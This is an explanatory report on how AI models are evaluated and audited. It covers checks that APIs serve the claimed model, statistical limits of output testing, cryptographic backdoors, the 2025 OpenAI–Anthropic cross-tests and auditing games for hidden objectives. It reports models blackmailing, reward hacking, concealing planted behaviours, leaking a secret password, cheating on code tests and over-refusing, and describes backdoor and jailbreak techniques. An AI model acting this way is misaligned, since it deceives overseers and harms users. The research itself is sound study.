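If one model wrote both collections, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two genuine answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two of the service's answers, but a genuine answer and one from the service match at only 8. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 16 = 8. The researchers can check whether chance could explain a given distance by repeating the calculation many times with both collections drawn from the genuine model. In trials on models they had deliberately altered, the test typically detected the change about 77% of the time.

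Of the 31 services, 11 failed, or 35%. This does not mean that 11 companies cheated. A provider may have stored the weights less precisely to save money, added a hidden statistical mark to the text or set up its software incorrectly. Some of the differences were large, however. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the genuine one as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another developer. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this.)

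Nobody outside the company has the genuine weights of a proprietary model, so researchers have to treat the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this to study "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It found 17 resellers used in the code of 187 research papers, and examined three closely. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check and another three deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of the questions in a medical test correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores also differed, and one was nearly twice the official value. Some published safety results may therefore be attributed to models that the researchers never tested.

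A newer method is cheap enough for routine use. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the pattern of choices can help identify them. The researchers used 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested all 240 ways of substituting one for another. They detected most of the substitutions with 250 requests per check, at a cost of less than five cents. However, a service running the right model could also fail the check because of a changed setting or hidden instruction. A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, which is one of the attack scenarios in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

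These methods could help check whether a released model is the one that was tested. An evaluator could record a model's fingerprint before release and compare the public product against it later. A match would be reassuring, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because the product's system prompt or filters might have caused it.

Developers can also cause confusion about which model is being evaluated. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that placed it second on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but LMArena objected that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena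 tightened its rules.

CMIP's naming rules make this kind of mix-up less likely. Every file carries the model's registered name and a variant label such as r1i1p1f1. The four numbers identify the run, its starting conditions, the version of the model's physics and the set of outside influences. If a centre had run one variant for a prominent comparison and released files from another, the labels would differ. CMIP depends on centres to label their files honestly, but it requires them to say which variant they used.

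An equivalent label for AI would have to specify the exact weights, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and how long the model may reason, since any of these can change the answers. A name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" is too vague. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and so may differ from the figures it first published.

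### Why developers hold outputs back

Climate centres publish their files for other people to use. AI companies particularly worry that a rival will collect a model's answers to many questions and train its own model to reproduce them, a technique known as distillation. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on answers from its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers in the same month. Both companies have a commercial interest in keeping rivals out, and outsiders cannot easily check their account data.

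Chains of thought and token probabilities would be more useful to a rival than final answers, because they show the model's intermediate steps and how likely it was to choose each alternative. This helps explain why developers are more willing to share final answers. The risk of helping a rival is a weaker argument against publishing the results of a standard test, because a few thousand answers is a tiny number compared with 16 million exchanges. But later models might train on the published questions and answers, and their scores on the same test would then mean little.

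Some outputs also give away facts about the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token it could produce:

scores = table × internal numbers

Suppose a model computes its scores for 100,000 possible tokens from only 5,000 internal numbers. The lists of scores can then vary in only 5,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out the number 5,000, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. Token probabilities contain nearly the same information as the scores. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use these probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture.

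Other outputs are dangerous in themselves. If an evaluator asks a model for help with a biological weapon and the model succeeds, the transcript contains that help. Charnock and colleagues note that test transcripts may include information about specific pathogens or describe weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. They suggest that companies remove sensitive passages that are not central to the results, restrict the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, or use non-disclosure agreements.

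A developer can still publish how often the model succeeded, but this figure is easier to trust in some fields than in others. In the Zero Energy test, a model passed if it recovered a particular piece of password data, which leaves little room for dispute. With laboratory instructions, an expert must judge whether they would work, and a second expert cannot check that judgement without reading them.

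## What can outputs prove about an AI model, and what can they never rule out?

One output can prove that a model can do something. If a model writes a program that breaks into a test computer, we know it can write such a program without seeing its weights. One output can also prove that a safeguard can fail. But no number of outputs can prove that a model will never do something, because some inputs will always be untested. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token messages, and frontier models accept much longer ones.

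A success is convincing only if the model is unlikely to have produced it by luck. A model can guess the answer to a four-option question a quarter of the time, but it can't take over a defended network by guessing. When GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, the first attempt proved the ability, at least for the version and settings that AISI tested. The other 11 helped to show how reliable it was but left some uncertainty, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

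### What a clean record is worth

If testers see no failures, they can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. Suppose that a model fails on each use with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. Then:

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. To set a cautious limit, testers look for the failure rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record:

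(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it when a clinical trial turns up no case of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that such a trial does not show that the drug never causes the side effect, and that regulators require the companies to set an upper limit on the risk.

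Suppose that people send a chatbot 100 million similar requests a day. Even a long clean test leaves room for many failures:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row. But after 10,000 clean trials, the company cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, it would have to run as many clean trials as the public sends requests in three days. Whether 30,000 is too many depends on the type of failure, since a company might accept that many clumsy answers but not that many usable recipes for a nerve agent.

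These limits are also optimistic, because AI tests rarely meet the conditions behind the formula. An evaluator who runs 100 prompts 100 times each gets 10,000 answers, but if failures depend mainly on the wording, he learns little more than he would from 100 trials, which leave a limit of 3%. The 500 reworded requests for a nerve agent in the earlier example have the same weakness, since they are all versions of one request.

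The formula also holds only if testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In AI testing, another program usually checks the answers, because there are too many for people to read. If that program catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

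Above all, the limit applies only if real use resembles the test. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. For example, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had a program play users with apparent delusions. The models generally pushed back at first and suggested that the user seek help, but after a few more messages, some began to encourage the delusion.

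A test that uses only single messages would miss this. Suppose 1% of real conversations are long ones of this kind and the model fails in a tenth of them. It then fails in 0.1% of all conversations, or 100,000 a day, even though 10,000 single-message trials without a failure seemed to put the maximum at 30,000 a day.

The limit is also an average over all users, so it offers little assurance against someone who is trying to make the model fail. An attacker can try hundreds of wordings, then reuse and share any that work. The model's failure rate for him may be close to 100%, even if ordinary users almost never see a failure.

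A model might also behave badly only in circumstances that the test does not include. AISI tested whether three of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage AI research and found no instances of sabotage. But it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, which the test might not catch. A model could also do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

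### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

The rule of three assumes that testers are as likely as other users to encounter a failure. A dishonest developer could try to build a model that fails only for people who know a secret. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible in principle. Their backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's answer by altering the input slightly.

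"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor. For a fee, it tells applicants how to make a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

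The theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". It assumes that the model's trainer is malicious and that the auditor can use any method a computer can finish in a reasonable time. It also assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Software companies use these to prove that an update comes from them, and much of computer security already depends on nobody being able to forge them.

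Under these assumptions, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor who is limited to queries has practically no chance of finding it:

chance that the auditor finds an input on which the altered and original models differ ≈ 0

This holds even if the auditor can query the original model as well as the altered one, which is more than a real auditor could expect. Someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make another such input without the key. The backdoor can also survive some further training by the customer.

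If the bank tested such a model on 10,000 applications and found no errors, the limit from the rule of three would be correct, because ordinary customers would practically never trigger the backdoor by accident. But the limit would be useless against a customer who had bought the secret from the company.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered an auditor who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. Their result for this case is much narrower, covering only two simple kinds of model. One is a neural network with a single hidden layer, and the other uses a technique called random Fourier features. Both start from random numbers, and the malicious trainer tampers only with these. No efficient method can then distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

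The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Its proof supports this for auditors who can only query the model, but for auditors with full access it does so only for the two simple kinds of model. A frontier language model has many layers of trained weights, so the full-access result does not establish that a backdoor in one could escape an auditor who examined its internals.

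The theorem also gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such backdoors, which someone has to build deliberately. A language model may well pick up bad behaviour from its training data, and testers may well miss it, but the proof doesn't imply that finding this behaviour would be as hard as forging a signature.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this distinction for one common type of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to misbehave when an input meets a secret condition. If the model learns the condition only from the answers attached to those examples, then a defender who knows the training method and has as many examples can learn it the same way.

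Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights each. When the secret was simple, the attack became more successful as the defender's reconstruction of it improved. When the secret was cryptographically hard, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

This only partly reassures an outside evaluator. Kaneko's defender can see the whole model and already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but an evaluator who can only query the model may not know there is a backdoor to look for. For language models trained in the usual way, experiments in which one team hides a behaviour and another tries to find it are better evidence than either proof.

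### The strengths of output tests

Outputs are often the best evidence outsiders can get for finding faults in models and comparing them. Anyone with an ordinary customer account can test a model's outputs and repeat the test when a new version comes out, and everyone can read the results. If a model has written instructions for a bomb, its developer can dispute how often that happens but not that it can happen. A claim about what a pattern of activations means is much easier to dispute.

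The startup Gray Swan uses outputs to compare models from many developers. In December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported Gray Swan's results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra's reward hacking rate was 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. A customer can use such a difference to choose between these models without access to their internals. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and has the final say on their conclusions, though it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

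### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company included its own models for comparison. Both published their results on August 27, Anthropic in Bowman and colleagues (2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025).

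Neither company gave the other its weights. The testers used the companies' paid developer interfaces, and each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models so that they would not interfere with the tests. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI saw some of Claude's reasoning, since its report quotes passages of it.

Anthropic had a version of Claude play users and invent situations in thousands of simulated conversations, starting from about 250 written ideas. A second copy of Claude scored the results, usually with the model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as for drug recipes or advice on planning terrorist attacks, and usually a simple direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 also helped with some of these requests, but less readily. The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's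 best models or better on most of the tests, although it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. When asked factual questions without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and got more right, but made more things up. The Claude models were more easily fooled when a tester rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past.

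Some answers would have been hard to predict from any other evidence. In one test, OpenAI told Opus 4 to keep a password secret and then tried to trick it into repeating its instructions. The model's reasoning identified the trick and concluded that it should return nothing, but its answer included the password.

Other answers were ambiguous. The Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests that OpenAI had translated into less common languages such as Guaraní, apparently because they had not understood them. A later model with better Guaraní might comply, so these answers are not evidence of a strong safeguard.

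OpenAI also used 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive people or break rules. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that using it would bring a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model, and o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least on average. OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which a model never misbehaved, but by the rule of three, a model with no failures in 100 runs could still misbehave up to 3% of the time.

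Both companies warned against treating their numbers as a ranking. Their test designs could make a model look better or worse than it was. OpenAI had developed most of its 13 scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built some of its tests around Claude's known problems. In its simulated conversations, Anthropic ran the Claude models without their extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini reasoned as usual. It also made OpenAI's models use tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations.

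Grading caused problems too. On a test of resistance to trick wordings, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. The grader often recognised a blunt refusal but marked a model down for steering the user towards something harmless.

Bowman and colleagues recommend treating one set of their tests, on blackmail and similar behaviour, as "existence proofs" that the models will do these things for certain prompts. In these tests o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had changed the scenario for these two models, so their rates can't be compared with those of the others. The finding that both can resort to blackmail does not depend on the exact rates. Anthropic has since described such failures as starting points for measurement,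 because once researchers have seen a model alter records or hide a change to a program, they can test how often other models do the same.

The exercise was useful despite these limits. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found areas where OpenAI's models could improve, and Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse in its next model, Claude Opus 4.1. But each company brought its own tests, whereas climate centres run a common experiment for CMIP. OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make future rounds easier.

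The companies came close to a second round. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported a possible agreement. Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that talks were still under way, and that the agreement would be legally binding and would again cover only the models on sale, through the ordinary interface. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), relying on another outlet's summary, wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

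Under the proposed terms, neither company could keep the data from its tests. This would make it harder for either to train a model on the other's answers, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the grading later. Climate scientists can make such corrections because they can reanalyze old CMIP files when they find a better method.

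## Does access to a model's internals help find hidden behaviour?

Access to internals has helped auditors find some hidden behaviours, but less reliably than its proponents suggested. In a 2026 experiment on 56 models, the three most successful tools used only text, but they needed more control over it than many public services allow. No tool helped much with the best-concealed behaviours.

A hidden behaviour is something a model does in certain circumstances but does not disclose when asked. Finding one is harder than measuring a known fault, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

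### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor querying a model cannot try every input, so he must guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that nobody imagined. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because language models often give reasons that do not match how they reached their answers.

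An auditor with access to gradients can use software that repeatedly calculates and makes the change to the input that would most increase the chance of a bad answer. By 2024 researchers had strong evidence that this worked on image-recognition models. It is harder with language models because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. Even so, researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the proprietary ones. These attacks showed that gradients were useful and that outsiders could get part of the benefit without the proprietary weights.

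Activations might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can only collect conversations in which the chatbot does not pander. With access to the activations, the auditor could train a separate classifier on them to predict whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier did no better than chance, the activations probably would not contain this information, and so the model could not adapt its answers to it.

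He would learn much less from the opposite result. If the program guessed correctly, the model's internals would contain information about the user's politics, but the model might never use it. A capable model's internals probably represent most of what a user writes, so auditors should not expect the reassuring result often. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods were imperfect and that the problem of analysing a large model thoroughly remained unsolved.

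They had firmer evidence for retraining, since several teams had already undone models' safety training with a small number of examples. But their paper was a survey, and they did not test whether auditors with access to internals find more hidden faults than auditors without it. Researchers have since studied this with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

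### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the results of one such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even if that meant exploiting the graders' faults. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

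All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The training data included documents that described the graders' faults, so a team could have made progress by searching the text, without examining any activations. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

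In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator, a language model that uses auditing tools without human help. It found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. In one example, an interpretability tool led the investigator to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this from the model's replies in chat. But the investigator had tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability, so its overall success rate does not show how much each contributed.

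### 56 models with planted behaviours

An AI investigator can repeat the same audit many times with different tools, which allowed Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) to compare the tools directly in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as constant flattery, were easy to notice. Others appeared only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, and another slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions.

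The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that behaved that way. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour about 51% of the time and those trained on conversations about 9%.

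The researchers therefore trained the models to conceal the behaviour, again in two ways. They trained half of the models only to imitate answers that did not reveal it. For the other half, they used a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions, and the confession rate fell to about 1% or 2%. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model and add to its system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten possible hidden behaviours. Another language model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, because a run could succeed with nine wrong guesses, and an auditor with that record would not be very convincing. The researchers ran the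 investigator 16 times on each model in each set-up, or 896 runs per set-up.

### The tools

Three of the black-box tools changed the format of the conversation:

- With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of plain text, with nothing to indicate that it is in a conversation.

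Each tool also had an aided version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator received all the results. A fourth black-box tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had already held with the model under investigation.

The white-box tools used activations:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic, such as the regulation of AI.
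- The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the table that the model normally uses in its last step, to see which tokens it might be leaning towards.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering changes the activations while the model writes, to push it towards a certain kind of answer.

To steer a model towards honesty, the researchers compared its activations at the end of an honest reply and a dishonest one, and added a multiple of the difference:

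steered activations = original activations + strength × (activations for the honest reply − activations for the dishonest reply)

They also tried steering the model towards the kind of answer that prefilling had produced.

### What the investigator found

Ordinary chat was enough to find the hidden behaviour in about a third of runs. Only the aided black-box tools improved greatly on this:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
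|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Aided text completion | 58.0% |
| Aided user sampling | 53.2% |
| Aided prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without aid | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on models trained on documents but not with KTO, where the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations but not with KTO. On models trained with KTO, they slightly lowered the investigator's success rate, by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

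The black-box tools' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Aided text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the others. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can write something similar when it continues plain text, while a model that acquired the behaviour in another way might have no such text to reproduce.

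The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chat alone. AuditBench therefore gives little reason to trust any of the tools to find a well-concealed behaviour, even though the best black-box tools scored highest on average.

Some individual results were more favourable to white-box tools. One behaviour was scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. In a version trained on documents but not with KTO, the investigator found this scepticism in only one of 16 runs using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight runs, after features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with aided prefilling and in 15 with aided text completion, so access to internals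 helped here but wasn't necessary.

None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, but aided user sampling did. When the model wrote messages as a user, it often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

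### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the results of the AI investigator, or "agent". They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never tried unaided text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway. The aided versions avoided these problems by generating many different inputs automatically, which explains much of their advantage.

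At other times, the tool distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and missed some behaviours it would otherwise have found.

The investigator also failed to recognise what some evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the answers the tests expected without solving them. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating. It also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic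 over the course of a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

The experiment shows only how much the white-box tools helped Claude Haiku 4.5. They may help a skilled person or a stronger model more. But that investigator would probably also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so the advantage of access to internals might not grow.

### How much access the black-box tools need

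The best tools in AuditBench are black-box in that the investigator only sends and receives text, but many customers of AI companies couldn't use them. A chat model normally receives text with special markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and its own replies, and on a typical chat service the company's software inserts these markers. An investigator needs control over them to use user sampling, which involves inserting the marker that opens a user's turn and letting the model write what follows, or text completion, which involves leaving the markers out altogether. Sheshadri and colleagues liken only their basic chat tools to what most developers offer through their programming interfaces.

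Some companies used to offer prefilling but have restricted it. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, a programmer called ProAndMax reports that Anthropic withdrew it when it released Claude 4.6. In a forum post titled *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), a user complaining of failed requests quoted the error message: the model does not support prefilling, and a conversation must end with the user's message. Both sources are informal, but the error message is specific.

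An outsider who can only use ordinary chat should therefore expect results closer to AuditBench's 35.5% than its 58.0%. Someone who can only read published answers to a fixed set of questions, as in a CMIP-style exchange, would probably do even worse, because they could not follow up on suspicious answers.

In AuditBench, the most effective extra access was a form of control over the format, which developers could give evaluators without sharing any weights or activations. Prefilling can make a model give answers it would otherwise refuse, so developers have some reason to be careful, but they could limit this access to evaluators they trust.

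### When a model reveals its reasons

A comparison between black-box and white-box tools also depends on how much a model reveals about itself. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. One type of model decided whether to buy a car based on facts such as its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten facts.

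Some models learned to explain their decisions honestly. Others learned to give a false explanation that cited the wrong facts, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra evidence, and had to predict its other decisions. The table shows how often it was right:

| Extra evidence | Honest explanations | No explanation training | False explanations |
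|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Reading a model's explanation of itself worked best when the explanation was honest, but made the predictions slightly worse when it was false. The gradient-based method still helped in the second case. The investigator could not know in advance which type of model it had, so a method that works on every type has an advantage even if it is not always the best.

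Gradients helped because they measure how much the decision would change if a fact changed. Most of the other white-box tools mainly registered which facts the model had read. As in the example about users' politics, finding information inside the model does not establish that the model uses it. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but 2.3% or less for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods.

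The gain from gradients was only three to five percentage points, and the models were much smaller and simpler than a frontier model. The gain was larger when the investigator had fewer decisions to work from. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching raised accuracy by about ten points on models that did not explain themselves honestly. Access to internals may therefore be most useful when an auditor has few outputs or when the model's explanations are unreliable.

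In a more realistic setting, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a similar dependence on what a model reveals. Their "model organisms" (models with a planted behaviour) were versions of a small Llama model trained to make biased medical decisions. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients.

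Wang and colleagues trained the models to choose the biased answers but did not teach them how to reason about those answers. When they asked the models to reason step by step, only some gave the patient's sex, age or race as a reason for the decision. Across the study's 163 models, an AI auditor with black-box access was much better at identifying the bias in models that openly used it in their reasoning. The correlation between how often a model did so and how well the auditor identified the bias was 0.79.

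All three white-box tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped the auditor identify the racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at identifying the age bias. Neither access to internals nor access to outputs alone was better in every case.

These results show that the chain of thought is particularly important to an outside auditor. If a bias appears there, the auditor can find it by reading patiently, without examining activations. But if the developer shows only a summary, or the model's stated reasons are false, the auditor loses much of what made black-box methods competitive.

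### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they can check whether an auditor finds them. The training used to plant a behaviour can leave obvious traces. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret. Auditors could often find the word by looking for a concept that was active inside the model but appeared nowhere in the conversation. A behaviour that developed during ordinary training might not stand out like this.

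Auditing games may make white-box tools look better than they would be in practice. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected answers that models gave to real users' requests, then changed each request to find out what had caused the answer. One model, Gemma 3 27B, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code calculated a random number from two values named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

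Karvonen and his co-authors then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a record of the original conversation and a proposed change to the request, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Claude could consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of a model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. Karvonen and several of his co-authors had worked on some of these tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

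The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in cases where the change did affect the behaviour, only 0.6% of the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the change caused the behaviour. In the code example, a tool might pick up both the name "max" and the wrong range of numbers, but Opus would still have to guess that the name had caused the mistake.

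This experiment tested explanations of a behaviour that someone had already noticed. In a real audit, a tool might be more useful for suggesting where to look, as it was with the bottled water. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But four cases are few, and an auditor has to notice a behaviour before describing it. The experiment also excluded steering and other methods that change a model's activations, because these could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict.

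Some disappointing results for white-box tools may also come from damage done to the test models when behaviours were planted in them. Wang and colleagues found that the original Pando training had damaged some models' ability to hold a normal conversation. When they retrained 80 of the models more gently, the logit lens became more useful mostly on those whose general abilities recovered most. In the medical study, however, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation.

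White-box tools are improving, but only modestly so far. Zhong and colleagues had an AI system spend about 25 hours trying to improve on the tools in their experiment. The best of the 78 variants it tested was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the existing tools on examples of cause and effect, or examining a model's weights as well as its activations. No one has yet shown that either idea lets auditors rely on internals to find natural behaviours.

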